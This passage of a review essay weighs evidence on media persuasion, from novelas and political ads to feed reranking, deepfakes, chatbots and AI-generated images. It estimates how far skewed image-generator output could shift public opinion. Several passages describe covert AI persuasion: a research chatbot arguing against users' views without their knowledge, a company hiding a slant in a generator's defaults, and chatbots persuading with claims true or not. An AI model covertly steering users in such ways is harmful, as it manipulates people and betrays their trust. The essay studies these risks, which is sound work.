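Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reran the analysis with the original data and code and got mostly the same results. But they found that the fall in tolerance of wife-beating depended heavily on one of six questions, which differed from Jensen and Oster's description of it. Without that question, the effect shrank and was only marginally significant. Cable also had no effect on women with no education, who made up 54% of the sample. In Brazil, by contrast, the effect was strongest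 among poorer and less educated women. Iversen and Palmer-Jones warn that the survey had little power to detect small effects, so its significant results may well be overstated.

The evidence is weaker still for *16 and Pregnant*, an MTV reality show that began in 2009 and followed pregnant teenagers through late pregnancy and early motherhood. Kearney and Levine (2015), in *Media Influences on Social Outcomes*, estimated that the show reduced teenage births by 4.3% and accounted for 24% of the total decline over the period. An earlier version of the estimate was 5.7% over 18 months, according to Brookings' *How MTV's 16 and Pregnant Reduced Teen Births*.

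MTV launched *16 and Pregnant* everywhere at once, so there was no area without the show to use as a comparison. Kearney and Levine instead compared areas by how popular MTV had been before the show began. If the show reduced teen births, they should have fallen more where more people already watched MTV. This method works only if teen births in areas with many MTV viewers would have followed the same trend as elsewhere without the show.

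Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner (2018), in *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions*, argue that birth rates in the areas compared would not have followed the same trend without the show. The estimated effect disappeared when they allowed trends to differ by an area's racial and ethnic mix or its unemployment rate. They also found an "effect" in years long before the show aired. In *Does Reality TV Induce Real Effects?* (2016), a reply to an earlier version of the critique, Kearney and Levine point out that the critics had reproduced every result in their paper. That confirms the arithmetic but not the disputed assumption. An effect that appears before its cause is a serious problem, so the 4.3% estimate shouldn't count as evidence about what pictures can do.

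### Campaigns, advertisements and Russian accounts

Studies of deliberate political persuasion usually find much smaller effects. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, argue that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections is zero. They found an average effect of zero across 40 field experiments, and again in nine new experiments of their own, which increased the evidence on personal contact tenfold. This does not rule out short-lived gains before voting day, like those from Rick Perry's advertisements in Texas.

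In 2020, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck reached a similar conclusion about advertisements from 59 randomised experiments. Their paper's title calls the effects small "regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver". *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* lists eight wrong numbers in the paper, none of which changes a conclusion. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran a preregistered field experiment on digital advertisements with more than 1.1 million impressions. They measured the effect on Democratic vote share in each precinct, so they didn't have to rely on what people say in surveys. The effect was small, and the estimate was fairly precise.

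In the largest of these tests, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) recruited 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users and removed political advertisements from some participants' feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election. Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout or how favourably people saw the candidates. The result was the same for Democrats and Republicans.

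Even if only a quarter of the Facebook users lost their political advertisements, a sample of this size could reliably detect an effect of about d = 0.03, or roughly 1.5 percentage points on an evenly divided yes-or-no question. But the experiment removed both sides' advertisements together, so any opposing effects would have cancelled out, and it did not measure what a large number of advertisements from one side would do. Most presidential advertisements also went to people who already supported the candidate's party, and the most common kind asked for money.

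A null result can also be consistent with a worthwhile return. A summary published by the Cato Institute, a US think tank, reports that in the study, $1,000 of extra spending for a party gained it at most 30 net votes. Earlier research estimated that television advertising gained about six votes per $1,000. The figure of 30 is an upper limit, not an estimate, but because it is above six, the data can't rule out that Facebook advertising was better value than television.

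Covert propaganda is closer to what someone might do with skewed pictures. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter*, studied the accounts that an organisation linked to the Russian government ran during the 2016 US election. They matched consenting users' Twitter accounts to surveys from April 2016, October 2016 and just after the election, and found no sign that seeing the Russian accounts' posts changed attitudes or votes. According to *Exposure to Russian Twitter campaigns in 2016 presidential race* (2023), a university announcement, exposure was largely limited to strongly partisan Republicans. People who already support a candidate can't be won over, so the campaign had few votes to gain from this audience.

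People saw the posts because of whom they followed, not through random assignment, so those who saw many differed from those who saw few. The result is still useful because the most likely bias would have made the Russian posts look more effective than they were. Strong Republicans were probably becoming firmer in their support for Donald Trump as the election approached, regardless of the posts.

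### Changing the order of a feed

A social media feed can be skewed even when every post in it is genuine. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited Democrats and Republicans who used X (formerly Twitter) and gave them a browser extension that skewed their feeds by reordering posts as they scrolled. A language model scored the text of each political post for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as animosity towards the other party or support for political violence. Posts with at least four kinds counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of an ordinary feed.

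The experiment ran for ten days in summer 2024, and the extension altered feeds during the last seven. In one group of 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and left the feed unchanged for the rest. For some participants in a separate group of 529, it added about 11 hostile posts a day, taken from other participants' feeds. Everyone then rated how warmly they felt towards supporters of the other party, from 0 to 100.

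People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party's supporters 2.1 points warmer than their control group did, and people who saw more rated them 2.5 points colder. Each result was barely significant (p = 0.035 and p = 0.036) and would be weak evidence on its own. But the two experiments had different participants and control groups, and their effects went in opposite directions, as expected. Combining them gives a shift of about 2.3 points (standard error 0.76), about three standard errors from zero.

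Piccardi and colleagues compare these shifts with about three years of growth in hostility between the parties. They asked the final questions the day after the experiment ended, so the comparison makes the effect sound more lasting than the evidence allows. People also felt about five points angrier while scrolling through the more hostile feed, but the difference no longer appeared in the final survey.

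About 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that users basically can't notice the reranking. So skewing the mix of genuine posts can shift feelings within a week without most people noticing. But the individual posts were not subtle, since one with four kinds of hostility is far more provocative than a picture of a male engineer. The model also scored posts without taking their pictures into account.

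In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 US users to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The feed was either X's algorithmic one or a chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts in time order. Some people therefore switched feeds, while others kept the one they already had.

Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with an uncertainty range of 0.04 to 0.21. Among people who switched, 41% disapproved of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change detectably. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no detectable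 effect on any political attitude, though this group was three times as large.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people followed. The algorithm promoted conservative posts, which led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. In the fading model, the shift lasted because users were still exposed to the activists' posts.

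The Facebook and Instagram test removed advertisements for six weeks. If turning off a source of influence can leave opinions unchanged even though turning it on changed them, the test is a poor measure of what years of earlier advertisements did, though still a good measure of what six more weeks would do. The evidence for this asymmetry comes from only 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, a minority who may differ from other users, so the finding needs to be replicated.

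### Why television looks stronger than advertising

The table puts the studies' effects on roughly the same scale. The figure for Piccardi and colleagues is based on an assumed standard deviation of 20 points for warmth ratings, and the figure for Brazil is based on treating giving birth in a given year as a yes-or-no outcome with an average of 10%.

| Study | Exposure | Outcome | Approximate d |
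|---|---|---|---|
| La Ferrara and colleagues | Years of Globo's signal | Giving birth in a given year | 0.02 |
| Allcott and colleagues | Six weeks without political advertisements | Views of candidates, turnout | None detected (0.03 would probably have shown) |
| Piccardi and colleagues | One week of a rearranged feed | Warmth towards the other party's supporters | 0.1 |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Seven weeks of X's algorithm | Views on policy and current events | 0.12 |
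| Gauthier and colleagues | Seven weeks of X's algorithm | Party loyalty | None detected |

The Brazilian effect is the smallest in the table, although it seems the most impressive. An experiment would need about 55,000 women per group to detect it in a single year, so a test the size of the Facebook one would have missed it. The researchers could detect it because they had census data for the whole country. The effect matters because it recurs every year and applies to millions of people, and couples who decide to stop at two children seldom reverse that decision. By contrast, a vote depends on what someone thinks on one day, and most of a passing influence has faded by then.

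The usual explanation for the contrast is that advertisements are brief and concern matters on which people hold strong views, while exposure to television lasts for years and concerns matters on which their views are weak. In Gauthier and colleagues' study, seven weeks of exposure to the feeds changed participants' views on current issues but not their party loyalty, which supports the part of the explanation about strength of views. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that deeper political identities may need much longer than several weeks to shift.

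"Weak" doesn't quite describe views on family size in Brazil, because people care a great deal about how many children they have. But Globo had a near-monopoly on novelas and so faced little opposition, whereas voters in a general election hear from both parties and can rely on party labels. This fits the earlier evidence that a competing frame more than halves the effect of a news story. It suggests that a skew can have the most effect where nobody is promoting the opposite view, even on subjects that matter to people.

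There is less evidence on length of exposure. Seeing rearranged posts for a week changed people's feelings, while seven weeks of X's algorithm left hostility between the parties unchanged, so the content of the exposure matters at least as much as its duration. None of these studies assigned people to different lengths of exposure, which is the only direct way to measure whether effects accumulate.

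Part of the contrast may also come from which studies become well known. Kalla and Broockman averaged every field experiment they could, including the many that found no effect. The television studies are well known because they found effects, and no comparable average includes the channels that changed nothing. The dispute over *16 and Pregnant* shows how easily trends that were already under way can be mistaken for an effect. The typical effect of a new television channel is probably smaller than the one found in Brazil.

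### Field tests of pictures alone

None of these studies isolates a subtle visual skew. Novelas combine pictures with plots and dialogue, advertisements carry spoken arguments, and both feed experiments changed which posts people saw, including the text. If pictures contributed to any of the effects, their contribution can't be separated from that of the other content.

Updates to image generators could in principle provide a natural experiment, because the skew changes on a known date for reasons unrelated to viewers. In Gupta and Brown's audit, men made up 81% of the people in Stable Diffusion XL's pictures and 70% in the next version's. But if a tenth of the pictures in a feed come from that generator, the update changes the share of men in the feed by only about one percentage point. If viewers gave the feed as much weight as Kay and colleagues found they gave a page of pictures, their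 beliefs about a familiar job would move by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Detecting that would take around 600,000 people per group.

A browser extension like Piccardi and colleagues' could produce a much larger contrast by replacing pictures in people's own feeds. If it raised the share of women among pictured engineers from 10% to 50%, Kay and colleagues' formula predicts a shift of 2.8 points in the estimated share. About 450 people per group would be enough to detect that. Effects on attitudes to candidates would be much harder to detect. An effect of d = 0.03 would take about 17,000 people per group, or about seven times as many in total as Gauthier and colleagues recruited.

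## Are AI-generated images more persuasive than other content?

The evidence from photographs, television and advertising carries over to image generators only if a generated picture persuades about as well as a photograph of the same thing. A generated picture might persuade better, because generators can make invented scenes look real, give any picture a professional finish, produce huge numbers of pictures and tailor them to each viewer. In the few direct comparisons, generated pictures were mostly about as persuasive as ordinary ones. The clearer advantage of a generator is that anyone can get almost exactly the picture they want.

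### Realism

Many people can't tell a generated picture from a photograph. In the two preregistered experiments in *Detection and Spill-Over Effects of AI-Generated Images in Political Messages*, 890 German speakers saw posts by invented campaign groups with real photographs or AI images, some of them labelled. Participants in the first experiment, who were mostly young and highly educated, were good at spotting the AI images. In the second, which used quotas to get a more typical sample, the average person struggled without a label. Viewers also mistake real photographs for fakes. In *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic*, participants correctly identified 82% of AI-generated political images but only 64% of authentic ones.

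People can fail to spot a fake image without being persuaded by it. In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) showed 212 US residents 20 false headlines with Midjourney images and 20 true headlines with real photographs. Participants rated how realistic each picture looked and how much evidence it gave for the headline, then rated their belief in the headline from 0 to 10. For false headlines, each extra point of realism was associated with 0.36 points more belief, and each extra point of evidence with 0.29 points more.

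These are correlations, and plausibility could explain much of them. A picture of a likely scene tends to look realistic, and a headline about a likely event is easier to believe. The experiment also can't show whether AI images persuade more than photographs, because no false headline appeared with a photograph or without a picture.

*Beyond textual disinformation* (Hameleers and van der Meer, 2026) made a more direct comparison in a preregistered experiment with 982 US adults. The experiment used two false stories, one about a missile strike on the missing airliner MH370 and one about a peace deal between Russia and Ukraine. Some participants saw only text, while others also saw an AI-generated still or a genuine video taken out of context. The AI images rarely did better than text alone. The video made the Ukraine story more credible than text alone did, but not the MH370 story.

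Hameleers and van der Meer collected their data in December 2023, and image generators have improved since then. But even a genuine video, which is as realistic as a picture can be, beat text for only one of the two stories. Better generators would therefore probably make a false story only somewhat more persuasive.

Realism matters even less for a skewed set of pictures, because it mainly helps someone who is faking an event. The gain in credibility that Grinfeld and colleagues found for repeated AI images also mainly helps such a person.

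### Polish

In *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures*, Long, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested whether people look more appealing in AI-generated portraits than in photographs. They took stock photographs of 12 people and used the app Remini to generate a new portrait of each. In a preregistered experiment, 817 US adults each rated three portraits, either all photographs or all AI images. Captions credited either an AI tool or a photography firm. The researchers assigned the captions separately from the pictures, so some were false.

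People rated the AI portraits 0.21 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale (d = 0.16). They rated the person's social attractiveness and trustworthiness only about 0.1 points higher on nine-point scales, differences well within chance. The experiment was large enough that an improvement of more than about d = 0.2 on either scale is unlikely.

Long and colleagues kept the same person in both versions, whereas Alvero and colleagues used invented people chosen for their looks and found that attractive AI faces gained relative to real job applicants. Together, the results suggest that AI generation changes how viewers judge someone mainly when it changes what the person looks like. An editor could get the same effect by choosing a more flattering photograph.

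The largest advantage for AI-made material comes from an undergraduate thesis, *Machine Influence* (Jain, 2026). Jain showed 868 US adults pairs of campaign flyers for candidates in an imaginary state primary. ChatGPT made half of the flyers and people designed the rest. Candidates were 6.7 percentage points more likely to be chosen when their flyer was AI-made, with a margin of error from 3.9 to 9.6 points. The AI flyers also made people more hopeful and less worried, but did not seem more authentic.

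The sample is respectable, but this is a student thesis and needs replication. It also compares design quality, not skew. The flyers contained words as well as pictures, and better human designers might have closed the gap. Participants were choosing between unfamiliar candidates in a primary, where appearances matter most. Contrary to the usual pattern, the AI flyers had an effect of 10.5 points among people who were very interested in politics and only 1.5 points, which could be chance, among the less interested.

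In *PVP* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), 2,521 Koreans rated 28,454 pictures meant to encourage behaviours such as not smoking. Half came from the image generator DALL-E and half from Google's image search, and the DALL-E pictures scored slightly higher. Participants rated how much a picture motivated them, which may be a weak predictor of whether they would stop smoking.

In the same project, using an image generator reduced the work of finding suitable pictures. Kim and colleagues wanted each picture to convey a specific reason, such as "others will appreciate a smoke-free environment". They kept about 14,000 images from each source, after discarding 133,556 from Google and 1,931 from DALL-E. They therefore rejected about nine Google images for every one they kept, and about one DALL-E image for every seven. A propagandist who wants a hundred pictures of one district looking slightly run-down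 would save labour in the same way.

### Reputations and deepfakes

A deepfake can damage a politician even when viewers don't believe it, according to *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). In 2021, Michael Hameleers and colleagues showed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands either a genuine political speech or a deepfake. The American deepfake made Nancy Pelosi seem to sympathise with the people who stormed the US Capitol, and the Dutch one made Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, appear to give an extreme speech against immigration.

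In *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026), participants found the deepfakes much less believable than the genuine speeches, but still thought less of the politicians after watching them. The damage was greatest among the politicians' own supporters. Fact-checks made people believe the videos even less, but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Most of the damage had disappeared by the final survey, five days after the experiment began.

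Some of this could be reasonable. Someone who thinks a video is 80% likely to be fake still sees a 20% chance that Pelosi said it, and might mark her down a little. But if doubt were the whole explanation, the fact-checks should have restored some of her standing. Perhaps the unpleasant scene stayed attached to her whatever people thought of its origin. (Other experiments have found that fact-checks can repair most of the harm from a fake video, so this part of the result may not be general.)

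The size of this damage can't be applied to skewed pictures, because these viewers heard a politician say something outrageous, and a photograph in which she looks tired gives them much less reason to change their minds. But the result suggests that viewers who know a picture is artificial may still be affected by it.

It's also unclear how much of the damage depends on seeing the politician. Barari, Lucas and Munger's *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* found that deepfake videos were about as credible as the same kind of misinformation in text or audio. In an Irish experiment described in PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, invented stories about politicians appeared as video, audio or text, and the deepfakes did not consistently do more harm than the text.

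### Conversation as a benchmark

The strongest evidence of AI persuasion comes from chatbots. In a 2025 experiment published in *Nature*, more than 2,000 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. This was roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. In Canada and Poland the shift was about ten points.

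So far, the evidence that AI persuades as well as people do is clearer for chatbots than for generated images. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports experiments with 16,088 conversations, in which AI models changed political attitudes more than expert human persuaders did. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizeable effects on behaviour.

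A partisan news picture has a much smaller effect. In Caprini's experiment, the gap between Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning pictures was about two points on most questions with a 100-point scale. Because the two pictures pulled in opposite directions, each moved people only about one point from neutral. That is similar to the effect of an advertisement and about a quarter of the effect of a chatbot, though the ratio is rough because the questions differ.

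The difference is most likely due to the amount of information conveyed. In a related set of experiments in *Science*, nearly 77,000 people talked to 19 language models about more than 700 political topics. Bailey and Torres report that the models were most persuasive when they gave many factual claims, whether or not the claims were true. A photograph of a run-down street conveys perhaps one such claim, which the viewer has to infer.

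A chatbot can also answer objections, but this may not make it much more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages from a language model were not clearly more persuasive than a single generic message. If so, a chatbot's advantage over a picture comes mostly from giving reasons, which a good leaflet can also do.

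### When the persuasion is covert

People in those experiments had agreed to a political conversation, so the results are a poor guide to what a company could do by quietly adjusting its product. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested that directly, using the closest text equivalent of a subtle skew. The researchers built a chatbot with the usual features and recruited 3,160 people to use it. After four weeks, the chatbot began to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but only when the subject could come up naturally. Others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

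Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, these effects correspond to shifts of about 1 percentage point (indistinguishable from zero) and 21 percentage points.

The table compares these results with those of Powell and colleagues, who tested two photographs of the war in the Central African Republic. It uses half the difference between the two photographs' effects, which assumes that each one moved people equally far from neutral.

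| Exposure | Approximate shift from neutral (d) |
|---|---|
| One open conversation with a persuasive chatbot | 0.36 |
| One news photograph alone | 0.13 |
| One news photograph beside an article | 0.04 |
| Eight weeks of covert arguments from a chatbot | 0.03 |

The covert chatbot had so little effect partly because it rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and conversation prompts to create more opportunities. An image generator has an opportunity in every request for a picture of an engineer, because the picture has to show someone with a particular appearance.

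Rarity only partly explains the covert arguments' weak effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that these arguments moved the people who received them by only 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those whose chats had offered the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The covert mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. A passing mention in a chat about something else had little effect, and a picture on a slide about something else is a similar kind of exposure.

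One possible advantage of pictures over arguments is that viewers may not scrutinize them. Participants were slightly more likely than the control group to say that even the restrained chatbot was trying to persuade them (0.13 standard deviations), and slightly less willing to go on using it (0.11). In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a chatbot was less able to persuade people who thought it was politically biased. A set of images in which nine out of ten engineers are men makes no explicit claim for viewers to object to, so it could avoid this resistance.

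It is unknown how much of a skewed picture's effect depends on people not noticing the slant, because measuring this would take an experiment that shows people the same pictures with and without a warning. Concealing the slant can only preserve an effect that the pictures already have. That effect is large for beliefs about unfamiliar jobs, so concealment could matter a good deal there. The effect on policy opinions is much smaller, so there is much less for concealment to preserve.

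### Volume and tailoring

AI-generated images are cheap to make, so they can also persuade through volume. *Synthetic politics*, an analysis of posts on X about the 2024 US presidential election, found that software classified about 12% of the shared images as AI-generated, and that about 10% of users shared 80% of those. Most of the shared election images were therefore still ordinary photographs or graphics, which dilute any skew in the generated ones. The AI-generated share has probably grown since, and it may be far higher in the feeds of people who follow the heaviest sharers.

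Tailoring means fitting a picture to the person who will see it. A campaign could show the same policy with a farm in the background to one voter and a city street to another. Kim and colleagues collected their ratings to help build a system that tailors pictures this way. The four people who rated each picture agreed with one another no more than expected by chance. That could mean tastes differ, which would leave room for tailoring, or that the ratings are mostly noise.

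Their own tests suggest that the effect is modest. A model's predictions based on the picture and the message correlated at 0.23 with people's actual ratings. Adding each viewer's values raised the correlation to 0.25, which explains about one more percentage point of the variance. They also had language models write descriptions of tailored pictures, but they scored the descriptions with their own prediction model, so no one saw the pictures that the system would have produced.

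There is slightly more evidence on tailored video. In *Do microtargeted deepfakes have real effects on political attitudes?*, a deepfake aimed at a particular group lowered that group's opinion of both the politician and the party, but it worked on a much smaller group than the researchers had expected. For text, Argyle and colleagues found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of AI in elections, describes AI tailoring in campaigns as limited in both use and effectiveness.

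None of these studies compared the effects of tailored and generic still images on attitudes, so the size of any gain from tailoring is a guess. The text results suggest it is small. Images could be an exception if people's appearance has more influence when it resembles the viewer's, as in the experiment that blended voters' faces into candidates' faces. But that effect was mainly on candidates people hardly knew.

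### What labels do

Governments and platforms often propose labels for AI-generated pictures. In the two experiments in *It Works When It Works*, a label made people think that humans had played less part in making a political image, whether or not an AI had made it. A label wrongly attached to a real photograph would therefore mislead people about its origin. The labels did not change how true people thought the image was or whether they would engage with it.

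The side effects of AI labels are mostly on how people judge the picture or its source. Long and colleagues found that an AI caption lowered ratings of a portrait's quality by 0.15 points out of seven but did not detectably change judgements of the person. In the German experiments, labels made messages and their sources less credible to people far from the political centre. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, gave 2,870 UK adults the same article with either an agency photograph or a matching AI image, with or without a label. Average demand for the outlet's newsletter changed little, and participants were poor at remembering where the picture had come from.

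Labels don't seem to reduce persuasion either. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* describes a 2024 experiment in which labeling written political messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. The only direct evidence on skewed images is a test by AlDahoul and colleagues, in which attributing Stable Diffusion faces to an AI or an artist made no detectable difference to people's estimates.

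That is to be expected, because a label on one picture doesn't describe a skew across the whole set. A pupil who reads "AI-generated" under ten pictures of engineers still doesn't know how many engineers are women. A more useful label would describe the skew itself, for example by comparing the share of women among a generator's pictures of social workers with the share among real social workers. None of these experiments tested such a label, and it wouldn't help when an editor assembles an equally skewed set of real photographs.

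## What do these sizes imply for propaganda made with image generators?

Skewed pictures could change many people's views or almost nobody's, depending on who skews them, how many people see them and whether those people also see opposing pictures. Four scenarios are relevant here: an unintended skew in a popular generator, a company or state quietly tilting a generator's default output, a campaign flooding feeds with slanted pictures, and pictures tailored to each viewer.

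### Who would skew the pictures, and how

A skew can spread without anyone intending it. For example, a generator draws most engineers as men, users accept the first picture they get, and the pictures end up in slides and advertisements. The most relevant experiments, on pictures of workers, suggest that people's estimates of who does a job would shift by a few points if the job is familiar and by much more if it is obscure, but they give little reason to expect any change in votes. Because nobody chooses the direction of these skews, those of rival products can also cancel out.

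A company could choose the direction of the skew by tuning its model or adding hidden wording to users' requests, for example to make one region's streets look slightly shabbier than before. A government could order or pressure it to do so. Teachers, journalists and shopkeepers would then spread the pictures without knowing that they were helping the company or government. The closest evidence is the experiment with the covertly persuasive chatbot, which had almost no effect, though a skewed image generator would have many more opportunities to influence people. But the company could skew only the details that users don't specify, and users who ask for a clean, sunny street will complain if they don't get one.

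In *Don't Panic Yet*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay accept that AI companies might manipulate their own systems to please politicians or for their own ends. They expect people to notice all but the subtlest attempts, and a public backlash and legal action to follow. But they were writing about chatbots. A skew spread across hundreds of ordinary-looking pictures is among the subtlest forms of manipulation, so their argument gives little reason to expect that people would notice it.

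A campaign can generate thousands of slanted pictures and flood feeds with them from many accounts without the cooperation of the generator's maker. According to *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), an explainer from China's state news agency, Xinhua, former Facebook data engineer Frances Haugen says that propagandists can get past moderators by changing each post slightly until some get through. A subtly skewed set wouldn't need to do this, because no single picture breaks a rule.

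The best guide to flooding is research on political advertising, which mostly finds small effects. Generated images could still matter if their volume made up for weak persuasion, but Simon and Altay describe an experiment that counts against this. In 2023, Aggarwal and colleagues reported on a campaign that showed 1.7 million persuadable US voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, about three a day. It produced only small, though statistically detectable, differences in turnout.

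Simon and Altay point out that generators make tailored pictures cheaper to produce but not to deliver, because a campaign still has to pay a platform to reach each person. They also cite evidence that the gains from tailoring shrink once a campaign targets more than a few traits, and that voters dislike messages that fit them too closely. Most targeted spending uses a single trait, such as gender. Tailoring is therefore best treated as a way to make a large number of pictures somewhat more effective.

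### A rough estimate

A simple formula can turn the experimental results into an estimate for a whole public:

net shift = share reached × shift among those reached × share that persists × share left after competing content

The table works through a low and a high scenario.

| Input | Low | High | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the public reached | 0.2 | 0.8 | Guesses |
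| Shift among those reached | 1 point | 3 points | Experiments that measured people minutes after exposure |
| Share that persists | 0.25 | 0.5 | Experiments on other material, such as trivia statements |
| Share left after competing content | 0.5 | 1 | Experiments on framing, mostly text, for 0.5; an assumption for 1 |
| **Net shift** | **0.025 points** | **1.2 points** | |

If the points measure support in an electorate of ten million, the low scenario moves 2,500 people and the high one moves 120,000.

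The one-point shift is roughly how far Caprini's partisan news pictures moved people from neutral. The three-point shift is roughly what Kay and colleagues' formula predicts when the share of women on a page of pictures of workers changes by 40 percentage points. But Caprini measured opinions on policy and forecasts, while Kay and colleagues measured estimates of how many women do a job. A three-point change in an average estimate doesn't mean that three people in a hundred change sides, so the high scenario fits beliefs about how common something is much better than it fits votes.

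The persistence figures are the least well supported of the partly measured inputs. They roughly match how much of the illusory truth effect remained after a month and after a few days. If the effects of skewed pictures fade as quickly as those of Rick Perry's advertisements did, almost nothing remains after a week and the estimates in both scenarios are far too high.

The high scenario is 48 times the low one. Reach accounts for a factor of four, the size of the shift for three, and persistence and competition for two each. An experiment that settled how long the effects last would still leave a 24-fold gap. Knowing how many people see pictures that share a skew would narrow the gap more, and a platform could find that out from its own records.

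The four inputs would rarely all be high in a contested election, because rivals respond to each other's messages. They are more likely to all be high if a dominant image generator has a skewed default, since its images would reach a wide public and nobody would have a reason to publish images skewed the other way. The formula may underestimate the effect in that case because it counts one exposure, while a default lasts for years and its effects may accumulate.

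This estimate may also be too high, because it ignores the other pictures people see. If generated pictures make up a tenth of those someone sees on a subject, the three-point shift shrinks to 0.3 points and the high scenario falls from 1.2 points to 0.12.

### What campaigns have done so far

Generated pictures made up a small part of the 2024 US presidential campaign on Instagram. In *The Meme Is the Message*, Chang, Chen and colleagues collected 239,526 election images from April to August 2024 and used an OpenAI tool to detect the generated ones, which made up 5.2% of the content. This figure is uncertain because the researchers estimated that their automatic labels were 85% to 92% accurate, so mistakes could outnumber the generated pictures.

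Posts with generated pictures got fewer likes and comments than other posts. Memes got more, and generated memes got slightly more still. These are correlations, and likes don't measure persuasion, but they are evidence against the idea that a picture gets more attention just because it is generated.

Chang and colleagues found one pattern that looks like a portrayal skew. Software that reads facial expressions rated faces in real pictures about 5% angrier than generated faces, which it rated slightly happier and more neutral. Generators may tend to draw smiles, or users may tend to choose them. The software may also misread generated faces, since it was trained on real ones.

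*A new face of political advertising?* (Geise, Luther and colleagues, 2025) examined the Instagram accounts of Germany's main parties and their youth wings during the six weeks before the federal election of February 2025. It classified 68 of the 1,868 images (3.6%) as AI-generated. The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) posted 39 of these, and the Social Democrats' youth wing posted 13. None of the 68 was labeled as AI-generated, and about three quarters looked like photographs.

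These pictures are closer to subtle skew than deepfakes are. Only four showed a politician, while 26 were portraits of "ordinary citizens" who don't exist. A picture of an invented family under a slogan about cheap energy gives a fact-checker little to refute. The party chooses the invented people's age, skin colour and mood, and can make the same choice every time. Geise and colleagues did not measure whether the pictures changed anyone's mind. They identified generated images by eye, and 59% of those they found had faulty textures or unrealistic surfaces, so they may have missed the more convincing ones.

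The use of AI in political advertising in the United States grew sharply in 2026. Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* counted 33 AI advertisements by May, 70% of them from conservative or Republican sponsors. By October, the project had found 220, worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives a later total and reports that 90% of the advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republicans. The true total is probably higher, because the project can easily miss AI use that a sponsor doesn't disclose, and in May only 48% of the advertisements carried a disclaimer.

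Most of these advertisements were not subtle. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026), campaigns used AI almost exclusively to attack opponents. One group paid six figures to show a fake James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, singing in a dress about gender transition. Talarico responded with an advertisement in which he walked past television sets playing the attacks and denied them one by one. Another of his advertisements carried the line "Made by humans, not AI", according to Shuham's *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (2026).

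Talarico won, and Republicans lost races up and down the ballot. Javaid (2026) draws the conclusion in the headline, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. The results make it hard to believe that AI advertising is decisive. But they can't rule out a small effect, because nobody knows how the same races would have gone without the ads. An effect of one or two points would be indistinguishable from other influences on a midterm election.

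The campaigns therefore provide almost no evidence about subtle skew. They may have had little use for it. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) speculates that the videos were meant for influencers who already supported the candidate, since viral clips bring in followers and donations. A picture of a slightly shabby street is unlikely to go viral. Subtle skew may also have gone unnoticed, because trackers search for individual advertisements made with AI, and this method can't find a tilt across thousands of harmless pictures.

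### Does a small shift matter?

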